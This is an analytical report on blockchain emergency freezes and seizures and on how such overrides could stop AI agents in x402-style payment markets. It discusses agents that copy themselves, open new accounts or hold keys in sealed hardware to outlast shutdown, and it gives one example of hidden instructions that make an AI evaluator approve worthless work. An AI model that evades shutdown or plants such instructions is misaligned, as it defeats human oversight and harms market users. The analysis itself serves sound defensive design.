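Judge Margaret Garnett allowed a compromise on 8 May. Token holders could vote to send the ether to Aave LLC without violating the notice, but the restraint would still apply to the ether and would bind the company, yyctrader reports in *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*. The order did not decide who owned the ether. A week later, the judge postponed the hearing on Aave's request until June, according to OneKey's *NY Judge Postpones Hearing on Aave’s Bid to Unlock $71M* (2026).

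Delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, worried about the risk to themselves. In the forum discussion of Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), one asked whether Arbitrum's insurance would protect them as well as it protected the foundation and the council. Others pointed out that Aave's borrowers were still paying interest while the ether was frozen. The court's order protected voters from breaching the notice, but it also stopped token holders from freely deciding what to do with the money.

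By late May, DeFi United had restored the missing collateral, mostly with contributions from other projects. In August, Aave's deposits were still 43% lower than before the theft.

Waiting is also risky when the frozen asset's price changes. The ether that the council took after the Binance theft was worth about $19.0 million on 2 November and $15.2 million on 19 November, at Basis Desk's prices for those days. Its owner could not have sold any of it in the meantime.

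### A freeze that came in time and still failed

Sonic imposed a freeze within two hours of the Balancer theft, but 78.5% of the stolen funds escaped because the attacker could still sign approvals.

Many tokens let an owner approve a transfer by signing a message instead of sending a transaction. The message specifies an amount, a deadline and a second account that may take the tokens. Anyone can submit the message to the token's contract, which checks the signature and records the permission. The second account can then collect the tokens.

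Sonic's freeze blocked transfers that the suspected accounts made themselves. It could not stop the attacker from signing a message, which requires only the private key, or stop an unfrozen account from collecting the tokens.

A token contract can prevent this by refusing to move tokens out of a blocked account, no matter who requests the transfer. USDC works this way. Arbitrum's council avoided the problem by emptying the account, so any approvals the thief had signed were useless. An issuer can also destroy the tokens and issue new ones, as StakeWise did. After a theft from the protocol Yearn that same month, the issuer of pxETH destroyed about $2.4 million of the token in the attacker's wallet and reissued it to Yearn.

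These methods are more effective than Sonic's, but they do more to an innocent person's account when used on it by mistake. If Sonic wrongly blocks Dave, his tokens are still in his account when it lifts the block, but if Arbitrum's council wrongly moves his tokens, he has to persuade token holders to vote to return them.

### From stolen money to other people's money

Critics of the KelpDAO freeze mostly accepted that the money was stolen, but worried about what people would ask the council to do next. Duo Nine, the founder of a cryptocurrency community, told The Defiant that the freeze set a precedent under which "any assets on Arbitrum can be taken from your wallet" if there was a good justification. Defenders such as the security researchers Taylor Monahan and samczsun celebrated the freeze as a victory for the victims.

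The restraining notice partly confirms the critics' fear. Once an organisation that a court could reach controlled the ether, other claimants appeared within two weeks. But they wanted ether that the council had already taken, and the court did not order the council to take anyone else's. Both of the council's seizures concerned thefts that investigators attributed to North Korea.

Token issuers have gone much further. They block addresses without asking anyone who holds their tokens, and theft is only one of their reasons. Elem and Talmon list the following freezes:

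| Issuer | Whose tokens | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | Addresses linked to Tornado Cash | $75,000 |
| World Liberty Financial | Justin Sun, one of its largest investors | $107 million |
| Tether | Wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company, January 2026 | $182 million |

The freezes by Circle and Tether enforced or followed government policy, and the freeze against Sun arose from a dispute between a company and an investor. Tether has also frozen $344 million that US sanctions authorities linked to Iran. In July 2026 a New York court let families of 9/11 victims pursue that money to satisfy judgments against Iran (Patti (2026), in *9/11 Families Cleared To Pursue Iran-Linked Crypto Assets*). Creditors of a hostile state had already made the same kind of claim to money frozen after a theft.

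In *Crypto*, the economist Michel Santi (2026) calls such freezes a private justice system with neither judge nor deadline. He accepts that freezing stolen money protects victims, but points out that a mistaken freeze can leave someone unable to pay the rent. Issuers keep earning interest on the reserves behind frozen tokens. At a rate of 4%, $2.5 billion in frozen tokens would bring in about $274,000 a day. This gives issuers little reason to hurry when deciding whether to release the tokens, though it doesn't show that they freeze tokens to make money.

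In the Binance case, a court in Abu Dhabi supplied some of the missing procedure. On 18 November 2026 it granted a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion against the unidentified hackers. Some exchanges and issuers had refused to return frozen funds without a formal order, according to Rio Times' *Binance Wins US$6.5B Freeze in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The court also barred 18 named companies from unfreezing, destroying or reissuing the tokens without its permission, and set a hearing for 1 December on whether the companies should hand the tokens over.

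Five days after the order, the US Justice Department sued to confiscate more than $1.1 billion in stolen USDC. VOA's *Abu Dhabi court gives US orders priority* found that about $824.7 million was subject to both proceedings. Under the Abu Dhabi order, US orders prevail in a conflict, including binding instructions from agencies such as the FBI. Court supervision gave Binance a way to pursue its money but left much of the control with the US government.

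### A power its holders didn't know they had

A court can order a seizure even if nobody has yet shown that it is possible. In February 2022 a thief took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge and later used part of the proceeds as collateral for loans from MakerDAO. The thief managed the loans through Oasis, a company's website, and turned on an optional service to adjust them automatically. The service needed permission to operate the thief's MakerDAO accounts, and any four of 12 keyholders at Oasis could replace the service's code.

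On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to retrieve the assets. The keyholders changed the code and moved collateral worth about $225 million to a third party the court had authorised. Oasis said it had learned from outside security researchers only days earlier that its keyholders could do this.

MakerDAO's contracts worked as written. The thief lost the collateral because of a convenience feature that other Oasis customers had also turned on, probably without realising that it gave the keyholders access to their collateral. The case somewhat weakens the argument that a council should refuse to use its power for fear of setting a precedent, because a court can work out what keyholders are able to do from the code or from expert advice. A court has nobody to order only when the power does not exist at all, as with the contracts in *Van Loon*.

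### How many networks can freeze an account?

The exchange Bybit examined the code of 166 blockchain networks and found a working function for freezing funds on 16 of them. It judged that another 19 could add one with fairly small changes, which would bring the total to 21% of the sample. Some networks write the blocked addresses into the software, as BNB Chain did after its bridge exploit. On others, such as Sui, operators can add addresses to a settings file.

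VeChain's objection to the scan concerned who had authorised its blocklist. A vote in December 2019, after a theft, is a better basis for a freeze than one employee's decision, but it mainly shows that the community approved of blocking that thief. It doesn't establish who may add the next address, or on what evidence. Those questions matter more to someone deciding whether to keep money on VeChain than whether "hidden" was a fair description.

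The 21% is probably a minimum. Before April 2026, a search for freezing functions on Arbitrum would have found none, because the council's function existed only during one transaction. Basis Desk adds that on other chains built with Arbitrum's software, the same power belongs to whoever owns the chain. Gnosis Chain's operators recovered money through a fork, and operators elsewhere could do the same if enough of them agreed. A more useful survey would record how many people have to agree before a network can take money from an account, which is nine for Arbitrum.

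### THORChain refuses

THORChain's operators have taken the opposite position from Arbitrum's council. People can use their network without an account at a company, so it is a convenient last step for a thief. After the KelpDAO freeze, the attackers moved another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin through THORChain, according to The Defiant.

The dispute over whether THORChain should block stolen funds became serious in February 2025, when hackers used it to exchange much of the ether they had stolen from Bybit. The FBI urged exchanges, bridges and other services to block the hackers' addresses. A few THORChain operators halted trading in ether, others soon reversed the halt, and a leading developer resigned. After the Binance theft in October 2026, THORChain again refused to block the proceeds despite an FBI request.

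One argument for refusing is that a neutral network should treat every valid transaction alike. If operators block addresses for the FBI, other governments will send lists too, and the operators will have to decide which governments to obey. A thief can also evade a list of addresses for a while, because creating a new address takes less than a second.

However, THORChain's operators do stop the network when their own vaults are at risk. The automatic pause of 31 October, two days after the Binance theft, concerned 10 ETH. Critics can reasonably ask why a risk to 10 ETH of the network's money justifies a stop when the theft of billions from others does not. The best answer is probably that a solvency check only compares two numbers, whereas a blocklist requires operators to judge where each coin came from. That difference is real, but operators also earn fees from the thieves' swaps, so staying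 neutral does not cost them money.

A thief who can use THORChain still has to move the funds there before anyone freezes them. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) reports that the 18 companies in the Abu Dhabi case held about $2.85 billion in intercepted tokens, or roughly 45% of what Binance lost. Issuers and custodians can therefore intercept a large part of the stolen funds even if the operators of one important network refuse to help.

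### What could keep the power limited

On Arbitrum's forum, the freeze's supporters mainly answered critics that everyone could have known about the council before using Arbitrum, and that only a later vote could release the ether. The first point is true, but users who know that the council can replace contracts in an emergency still don't know what it will treat as one. Several people who praised the freeze asked the council to publish criteria for what justifies a seizure, who may request one, and what it must disclose afterwards. The council had acted "with input from law enforcement", and they wanted to know how much that input had influenced the decision.

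Elem and Talmon take some possible limits from constitutional law. Emergency powers should be a last resort, the law should state them explicitly, and their use should be proportionate and serve only to end the emergency. If Arbitrum's council could act only to end an emergency, it could hold stolen ether but could not collect a debt or enforce one side's claim in a business dispute. This limit would not bind a court, but it would give council members a public reason to refuse an informal request.

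The later vote gives users limited protection because it decides only what happens to money the council has already moved. If the council takes Dave's ether by mistake and voters lose interest, the ether stays where the council put it. If the money instead went back automatically after, say, 60 days unless voters confirmed the seizure, those who wanted to keep it would have to win the vote. But a thief would then get everything back if too few people voted or a court delayed the vote, as nearly happened with the KelpDAO ether. A longer deadline, or one that a court could extend, would reduce that risk.

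Nine of the council's 12 members must sign a seizure, so any four can prevent one by refusing. To force a seizure, a court would need authority over at least nine members, which is harder to get when they are spread over several countries. Spreading them out also makes it harder for a court to have seized money returned to an innocent owner if four members refuse to give it back.

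## How AI agents use blockchains today, and what can already stop them

Arbitrum's council seized ether worth tens of millions of dollars, but most payments attributed to AI agents are worth ten cents or less, too little to convene a council over any one of them. Stopping an agent from spending requires intervening at its account, at the companies that relay its payments, or at the level of a whole token or network.

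### One payment under x402

The most widely used protocol for these payments is x402, which Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare incubated and which launched in May 2025, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. It is named after code 402, "Payment Required", an existing reply that web servers had rarely sent.

Suppose Alice's agent needs a search result that costs one cent. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, describe how such a payment works:

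1. The agent requests the result from the seller's server.
2. The server answers with code 402 and its terms, including the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorization to move one cent in USDC from its account to the seller's, and repeats the request with the authorization attached.
4. A facilitator, a company that relays such payments, submits the authorization to a network such as Base and pays the gas.
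5. The seller delivers the result.

The agent needs no ether because the facilitator pays the gas. The facilitator can't redirect the money because the signature covers the amount and the recipient.

| Who can act | What they can do | How the agent could still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Wallet provider | Refuse to sign, or sign only within a spending limit | It holds its own key |
| Whoever funds the account | Stop adding money | It spends what is left |
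| Facilitator | Refuse to relay the payment | Another facilitator relays it, or the seller submits it |
| Circle, the issuer of USDC | Block the agent's or the seller's address, or pause USDC | The seller accepts another token |
| Coinbase, which runs Base's sequencer | Leave the payment out of its blocks | It uses another network, or forces the payment through Ethereum |
| Seller | Refuse to serve the agent | It finds another seller |

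The wallet provider is usually best placed to act, since it can stop one agent without affecting anyone else. A provider that holds the agent's key can also check a payment before signing it, so *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), a report by the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs, somewhat overstates the problem when it concludes that confirmation steps, holds and review queues "have nowhere to sit". The report is right that nobody reviews a payment between the agent's signature and the transfer. The check before signing has to be automatic, since paying a person to review a one-cent purchase would cost far more than the purchase itself.

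Hodge notes that agents' payments are too small to reach most limits on payment size and too frequent to stay under most limits on the number of payments. A limit on an agent's total daily spending would probably work better than either.

Even an agent that holds its own key can't spend more than its account contains. If Alice puts in $5 and a faulty agent makes ten one-cent purchases a second, the money runs out after 50 seconds. This limit is easy to set and reliable, unless Alice has set the account to refill automatically.

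Facilitators can stop many more payments at once. On Base, one facilitator handles 63.5% of payments, and on Solana the largest handles 67.7%. This concentration is easy to overlook on Base because facilitators there use 129 addresses. Ling and colleagues noticed that nine of these addresses each had between 3.24% and 3.26% of the traffic, and inferred that one operator was spreading its payments evenly among them. If the largest facilitator shut down, most x402 payments would fail until sellers switched to another.

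Circle has even wider power, because it could stop nearly all x402 payments by pausing USDC. Hodge found that USDC made up 99.6% of the value paid through x402. The pause would also stop every other use of USDC on that network, including by people trying to repay loans. Circle could instead block a single address, but an agent with a new key can use a new address.

Coinbase can leave an agent's payments out of Base's blocks. The agent can force them through Ethereum, but that takes too long when it needs a search result immediately.

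None of this helps Alice if the seller takes the cent and delivers nothing. The blockchain records the payment but not the delivery, so whether she gets her money back depends on the seller.

### Why the counts conflict

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Chainalysis, another tracing company, counted more than 138 million x402 payments on Base. The count begins in May 2025, according to BTC-ECHO's *USDC im Aufwind?*, and over 87% of the payments were for ten cents or less. OpenZeppelin (2026) cites a higher count for a shorter period from Keyrock, a cryptocurrency trading firm.

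| Whose count | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis (Base) | May 2025 to September 2026 | Over 138 million | — |
| Ling and colleagues (Base) | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Ling and colleagues (Solana) | The same | 49.5 million | $9.0 million |
| TRM Labs (Base, Solana and Polygon) | From May 2025, published in September 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
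| Keyrock | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | Over $73 million |
| Visa, after adjustments | From May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |

Some of the differences come from the choice of networks. Ling and colleagues don't add their two figures together, because they had to count Solana's payments less precisely. The rough sum is $53.2 million, very close to TRM Labs' total. Later growth can't explain Keyrock's larger value, because Keyrock's period ends first.

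The definition of an x402 payment matters much more. The request and the price stay off the blockchain, and the signed authorization looks like any other authorized transfer of USDC. Ling and colleagues therefore counted only transfers that known facilitators relayed. Counting every authorized USDC transfer on Base would have given a value of $772 million. Counting every USDC transfer from any address that had ever relayed an authorized one would have given $42.3 billion, about 960 times their figure.

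These payments also look like sales in some databases. Dune's *Agentic payments*, part of the instructions for a blockchain data service, classifies them with "high" confidence as commerce between businesses. The classification relies on labels, so a customer who adds up the entries may mistake them all for purchases.

The totals are also easy to mistake for current activity. Of the 136.7 million payments that Ling and colleagues counted on Base, 107.3 million (78%) were made in November and December 2025. Meanwhile, the number of paying accounts fell from 175,234 in October to 46,791 in December. In the first half of 2026, Base processed about 145,500 payments a day. At that rate, Base would have added another 14 million between late June and the end of September, but Chainalysis's total for September is only slightly above the June figure. Either the two sources count payments differently,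 or activity slowed sharply over the summer.

### Accounts that pay themselves

Much of the boom consisted of accounts paying themselves. In November 2025, three accounts did so about 27.1 million times and then stopped within two seconds of one another. An account with $1 can add $1,000 to the total value by paying itself the same dollar a thousand times.

Other operators moved money in a circle. One gave 337 accounts $40 or $50 each, and they made 31.6 million payments to another account in the same group. That account received $415,765 and returned 98.3% of it to the original funder. The remaining $6,917 is about 0.02 cents per payment.

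Ling and colleagues sorted all the payments on Base by what the record can prove:

| What the record shows | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| An account paid itself, or the money never left a closed group | 21.2% | $23.9 million |
| Payer and recipient belong to one linked group, but some money leaves it | 63.8% | $7.4 million |
| The recipient is outside any known group | 15.0% | $12.8 million |

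Public rankings list services by number of completed payments, and some projects promote their tokens with the same number, so operators have a reason to inflate it. Doing so costs them almost nothing. Facilitators paid the gas for all 136.7 million payments, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000, with a range of $96,000 to $554,000.

The 63.8% may include some real purchases, because a company that manages accounts for many customers' agents might also fund them all from one source. Ling and colleagues do not claim that the operators have no genuine business. Their estimated range for independent spending is therefore very wide. At most $20.3 million was not provably circular, but only $187,861 demonstrably went from apparently independent buyers to services in the main public catalogue.

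The catalogue listed 25,163 services on Base, but they had only 811 payment recipients between them, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

Chainalysis's data are more encouraging. *Yapay zekanın kripto ödemeleri 138 milyonu aştı* reports that 70.6% of accounts first funded in the third quarter of 2025 received more money within 30 days, compared with 89.3% of those first funded in the second quarter of 2026. According to wallstreet-online's *KI-Agenten wickeln 138 Millionen Krypto-Transaktionen ab*, the median time between an account's funding and its first payment fell from 73 days in late 2025 to 18 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Chainalysis takes this as a sign that people now set up accounts for specific tasks.

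That may be true, but an operator who moves money in a circle would produce the same pattern, because they would refill accounts regularly and have no reason to leave them idle. In the data from Ling and colleagues, only about 2% of the accounts in closed or linked groups were active on just one day, compared with 73% of all accounts. The refill rate also excludes accounts that paid on only one day, and so most people who tried x402 once and gave up.

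A fee might discourage circular payments better than any attempt to block them. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and the number of daily payments fell by about 684,000. Ling and colleagues can't separate the fee's effect from that of operators winding down at about the same time. Still, an illustrative fee of a tenth of a cent would have cost the owner of the three self-paying accounts about $27,000. An honest buyer would pay 10% more for a one-cent search result, which is annoying but probably tolerable.

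### How many of the buyers are AI agents

Even a genuine purchase may not come from an agent, because a script that buys a weather report every hour follows the same five steps and leaves the same record as an agent would. TRM Labs therefore tried to estimate the agents' share from how the accounts behave.

It began with the $52.7 million and removed self-payments, bulk payments from one or two buyers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. This left $25.62 million. Hodge then applied a permissive test that counted an account as a possible agent if its payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. Possible agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value, or about $1.9 million. A stricter test also required the account to keep up this pattern for months, and either to appear in a public registry of agents or to have paid more than one seller. Accounts that passed this test made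 up only 0.6% of the remaining value, or about $154,000.

The permissive figure isn't a maximum, because an agent that always buys the same search service at the same price fails both tests, and Hodge acknowledges that many agents may work this way. A script that buys from several sellers at different prices could pass. But Hodge estimates that agents spend only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402. Even at the higher rate, 16 months would total $176,000, which fits the strict estimate much better than the permissive one.

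Most of the companies that publish these figures have a commercial interest in the subject. Visa helped build a competing protocol, the Machine Payments Protocol, which handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks. TRM Labs sells tools for monitoring payments, and Hodge's report ends by calling for more monitoring, though a low estimate of agents' spending does little to support that call. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) called this kind of commerce "incredibly small and experimental" in May. That description still fitted in September, going by TRM Labs' figures.

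Many real purchases may start with a person who asks for something during the day and might notice if the agent began to misbehave. Ling and colleagues measured how much each account's activity varied over the day, with 0 meaning constant activity. The median was 0.79 for accounts that paid services in the catalogue, but 0.08 for accounts in the provably circular group.

### Why it is hard to stop only the agents

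The registry that TRM Labs used, ERC-8004, is the obvious place for a network or token issuer to look for agents' accounts. It lets anyone register an agent, give it a payment address and publish a file describing its services. More than 170,000 registrations appeared on Ethereum, BNB Chain and Base between late January and mid-May 2026.

Few of these seem to be working agents. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one live service. Almost half of all registrations on Ethereum came from 446 transactions that each registered several agents.

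Blocking every registered account would therefore mostly affect placeholders, and agents could avoid the block by not registering. Serving only registered agents would be nearly as weak, since anyone can register. Sellers also cannot safely rely on the registry's reviews. Xiong and colleagues found that, on Base, faking or ruining a reputation costs about 0.3 cents and 90.6% of reviewers showed signs of coordination. After they removed the suspicious reviews, 86.8% of the rated agents on Base had none left.

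Anyone investigating a theft also has trouble identifying agents. A label, such as the title of Neutron's "AI Agent Takeover" proposal, is weak evidence that an agent was involved. To confirm that an agent stole or rescued somebody's money, investigators would need records from whoever ran it, such as the model's instructions and the commands it issued.

An agent that steals also doesn't need x402. It can sign ordinary transactions with its own key and pay the gas itself, so neither a wallet provider nor a facilitator can refuse them. The company that supplies its model or rents it a computer could still cut it off, if that company knew which customer was responsible. On the blockchain, people can still use the pauses, withdrawal limits, freezes and halts they already use against human thieves. These don't require anyone to identify an agent, but the ones that need several people to sign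 are no faster against an agent than against a person.

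## What carries over from blockchains to markets of AI agents

Pauses, withdrawal limits and freezes act on accounts and contracts, so they affect an agent's money in the same way as a person's. This makes blockchains an obvious source of lessons for markets in which agents hire and pay one another. But nearly all the incidents so far involved a fixed program and, as far as anyone knows, a human thief, and an agent differs from both.

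### Where the comparison holds

In both settings software controls money directly, and a mistake can cost a lot before anyone notices. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that people must set up safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant and real-time human oversight will often be impossible. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden market collapse usually blamed on automated trading. The blockchain record supports their argument, since even keyholders typically needed about half an hour to contain an attack.

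A market of AI agents, like a blockchain, need not have a single owner. In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three cases: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. In the last two, no organisation can stop the whole system on its own.

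Independent operators can act together, as BNB Chain's validators did. But there were only 26 validators, and a market could have thousands of agents with different owners. Any mechanism for stopping them would have to be in something they share, such as an escrow contract, a token or a network.

Agents can also read the rules before they deposit money, perhaps better than people can. Few people would study every change in a rollup's upgrade, but an agent could do so before the upgrade took effect, so exit windows might protect agents better than they protect people. But agents running the same model may all reach the same conclusion and withdraw within seconds. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026), a survey, recommends exploring market structures that encourage a variety of strategies, so that agents' behaviour doesn't become too correlated.

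### An agent usually has an off switch

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of autonomy. "Intelligence autonomy" is roughly the ability to work out what to do, and "execution autonomy" is the ability to keep running without anyone being able to interfere. An immutable contract has only execution autonomy. Most agents have a good deal of intelligence autonomy but little execution autonomy, because an administrator can shut down the server even if the agent has a wallet.

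For most agents, the simplest stop is for the operator to end the process, which doesn't cut off any other user of the market. Immutable contracts have no equivalent. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol, adds a switch at the wallet that lets the human owner freeze an agent at any time, after which the software holding the agent's key stops signing for it. The agent must not have direct access to the signing functions, because somebody who hijacked it could then sign without going through the freeze check.

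Pausing a wallet or a market does not stop the agents that use it. A paused contract does nothing until someone unpauses it, but an agent whose payment fails may look for another way to complete its task. Suppose Alice tells her agent to buy a dataset by noon, and the escrow contract is paused at eleven. The agent might send the money straight to the seller and lose the protection of escrow. A pause can therefore push agents into riskier transactions unless their instructions cover what to do during one.

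### Agents that hold their own keys

Some developers give up control of their agents. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people who had deployed such agents and analysed ten recorded talks. Many of these agents run in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The agent's key stays inside, so depositors needn't worry that the developer will take their money.

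The argument for credible commitment applies here too, with the same drawback. Hu and colleagues list the kill switch for such agents as "No by Default". A switch would require depositors to trust whoever holds it, which the design was meant to avoid. Without one, nobody can correct an agent that makes mistakes or that an outsider has manipulated. One developer described how people flooded an agent's Twitter feed with claims about a token until the agent treated the token as its own.

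The argument for leaving out the switch is much weaker for an agent than for a contract like Uniswap v2, because nobody can read a large language model and predict what it will do. A serious fault seems far more likely in an agent than in a few hundred lines of well-tested code, which makes it reasonable to accept more risk that an override will be misused.

Interviews by Hu and colleagues suggest that few of these agents are unstoppable, although they describe the agents as designed to be. One developer said that "most agents" collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to outside services. Another had added a kill switch to Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens and produce offspring. If the market value of an agent's token falls for two weeks, the server stops running the agent. This removes unpopular agents, but it would not stop an agent that makes its token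 popular through fraud.

A third interviewee said it is hard to prove that an agent has stopped for good and won't start up elsewhere. On a blockchain, by contrast, anyone can check whether a contract is paused. The interviewees were a small group, mostly developers whom the researchers found through one another, so their views don't show how common such designs are.

The danger grows when developers combine several kinds of independence. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes an agent that its operator can still stop in several ways, and considers possible extensions. If the agent earns its own income, its funder can't stop it by withholding money. If its key is in sealed hardware or split among several parties, the operator loses another means of control. If it can also create offspring, they may keep running after the original agent is stopped.

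The proposal therefore would not let agents both earn and reproduce until people have a way to vote for a pause. That is the right order, but a vote can be slow and, as at Neutron, cheap to buy. It would probably work better to let a small group pause the agent for a few days and require a vote to extend the pause.

### Stopping an agent that can copy itself

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe four levels of independence. At Level 1, a human sponsor pays for everything. A Level 2 agent earns enough to cover its costs but still stops if its host shuts it down, however much money it has. At Level 3 it can rent new servers and copy itself, and at Level 4 it can also adapt its methods when platforms try to block it. From Level 3, the agents as a group survive if

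λ_spawn > λ_takedown

where λ_spawn is the rate at which new copies start and λ_takedown the rate at which hosts remove them. If hosts remove 10 copies a day and 12 new ones start, the total grows by two a day.

Running copies of an AI agent costs money, so freezing payments can gradually shut them down. Suppose 20 copies share a wallet containing $1,440, and each costs $1 an hour to run. If someone blocks their income but leaves the $1,440, the copies can keep running for three days. If someone also freezes the wallet, the copies stop when their prepaid server time runs out. But if each copy has its own wallet, someone has to find all 20 wallets. Qu and colleagues expect shared wallets to come first, because developers can take a profit from them.

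Qu and colleagues recommend the power to freeze or seize agents' funds as a legal remedy, but they also claim that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet "at the protocol level", which is too strong. Sui's validators and Arbitrum's council have frozen other people's funds, and Circle can block USDC at any address. Agents that held only bitcoin would be much harder to stop, but fewer services would accept their payments.

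No agent seems to have reached Level 4. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 test in which the best agents completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to a professional standard, though newer models may well do better. They also cite a report of an agent that earned about $200 in a week from over 2,000 blog posts. At $1 an hour, which is among the lowest running costs they mention, a week costs $168, so the agent would have barely covered its costs even before transaction fees and failed attempts.

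An agent can evade a freeze even without copies of itself, by opening more accounts. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of government for agent economies, therefore requires a deposit of at least 1,000 units for each registered agent. At that minimum, somebody who wants 50 false identities has to lock up 50,000 units, but if they get the deposit back after a week, they lose only about 48 units in interest at 5% a year. The deposit is a serious deterrent only if somebody can detect the false identities and confiscate it before the owner gets it back.

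### A market with a fence around it

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, favors controlling the place where agents trade. It describes a "sandbox economy", a set of agent markets partly separated from the human economy. Agents might use their own currency, and people could supervise its exchange for ordinary money. A crash in the sandbox would then be less likely to spread to the human economy.

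The exchange point would work much like a bridge with a withdrawal limit, and would be just as attractive to attackers. It would also have to be hard to bypass. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that no single actor controls how separate such an economy is. Agents on x402 already pay almost entirely in USDC, which anyone can spend elsewhere, so a sandbox would have to give them a good enough reason to give that up.

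*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, describes the emergency powers in more detail. Its circuit breakers have several levels, from raising fees or limiting the activity of unusually fast agents to pausing all nonessential activity across the market. Every agent would also have a permanent identity linked to a verified legal owner.

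Higher fees should discourage spam but not theft, since a thief who pays a 1% fee on stolen money keeps the other 99%. The link to a legal owner would be more useful, because a freeze could then cover all of one owner's agents. But someone has to run the register and decide who may enter, and they could exclude honest competitors. On an open network, agents whose owners refused to register could trade elsewhere.

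### A $50 million escrow market

An imaginary market shows how the overrides would work together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for agents, describes an escrow job in which a requester chooses a provider, agrees with it on the work and the price, and locks the money in a contract. After the provider delivers, an evaluator assesses the work, and the contract pays the provider if the evaluator approves.

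Suppose the contract holds $50 million for such jobs, and a flaw lets a thief take $1 million a minute. The withdrawal limit in the table allows 5% of the original $50 million, or $2.5 million, to leave in any 60 minutes.

| Design | Loss |
|---|---|
| No stop | $50 million, after 50 minutes |
| Guardian pauses after 30 minutes | $30 million |
| Council acts after 75 minutes | $50 million |
| Withdrawal limit, and nobody acts | $50 million, after about 19 hours |
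| Withdrawal limit, and the council acts after 75 minutes | $5 million |
| Withdrawal limit, and a guardian pauses after 30 minutes | $2.5 million |
| Timelock on upgrades | $50 million |

The council is useless on its own but saves $45 million when the contract also has an hourly limit. The thief takes $2.5 million in the first two and a half minutes, must wait for the hour to end, and then takes another $2.5 million before the council acts.

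The limit matters even more if the thief can take everything in a single transaction. A guardian alone would then save nothing, but with the limit the losses would be the same as in the table.

A timelock protects against a hostile upgrade but not against the flaw, and it may delay the flaw's repair. In a hostile upgrade, someone who controls the upgrade key replaces the code, removes the withdrawal limit and takes all $50 million at once. With a 48-hour timelock, users could withdraw their money before the new code takes effect. But the limit also applies to them, so withdrawing everything takes about 19 hours, which leaves only 29 hours to notice the upgrade and start. Users would also need a way to cancel unfinished jobs, since their money is otherwise locked until the work is done.

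The limit works less well when jobs are short. In a steady market, the amount paid out each hour equals the amount in escrow divided by the average length of a job in hours. If jobs last 20 hours on average, $2.5 million leaves each hour, which equals the limit. If they last one hour, honest payments total $50 million an hour, and the limit would block 95% of them. A limit loose enough for that market would hardly slow the thief, who takes $60 million an hour.

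A market that runs at machine speed therefore needs a rule that distinguishes theft from ordinary traffic. For example, the contract could refuse to pay out more for a job than the requester had locked up for it. This check resembles THORChain's solvency check, but it runs before the money leaves. It would prevent losses from many coding errors, however fast the market ran.

It wouldn't stop a thief who deceives the evaluator. *SoK* points out that an escrow contract can work correctly and still pay for poor work, because the approval may have little to do with quality. If the evaluator is an AI model, Mallory could submit worthless work with hidden instructions that make the model approve it, and every payment would still match a real job.

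One remedy is to hold each payment for a while after approval. If Mallory gets $1 million of worthless work approved each minute and the council acts after 75 minutes, only $15 million will have left the contract with a one-hour hold, and nothing with a two-hour hold. Honest providers would have to wait two hours for their money, which may be acceptable for a $5,000 job but probably not for a search result.

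### Unfinished jobs and debts

A pause can harm a provider who has done nothing wrong. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that agents put up a bond before they take on high-risk work and lose it if they act maliciously or negligently. Suppose a market also takes the bond when work is late. Bob's agent has put up $1,000 and must deliver by 18:00, but the contract is paused from 15:00 to 21:00. When the contract restarts, the deadline has passed, and the requester can claim the bond.

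The contract should therefore extend every deadline by the length of the pause and add some extra time for slower agents to catch up, as Aave's grace period does for some borrowers. The extension should cover requesters too, because some escrow contracts pay automatically if the requester doesn't object in time. A narrower pause that stops payments but still lets providers deliver would cause less trouble, because Bob's agent could finish on time and wait for its money.

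A pause does more harm to an agent that pays its own running costs. An agent that spends $1 an hour and has $10 left would run out of money and shut down 10 hours into a 12-hour pause, even if the market owed it hundreds. Its requester would then lose the work as well. The market could reduce this risk by letting providers withdraw a small fixed amount during a pause, although a thief with many accounts could collect that amount from each one.

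Subcontracting is harder to deal with. Suppose Alice's agent hires Bob's for $100, and Bob's hires Carol's for $60 through another market. If the first market pauses, Bob's agent can't collect the $100 but still owes the $60. If it can't pay, Carol's agent may be unable to pay someone else.

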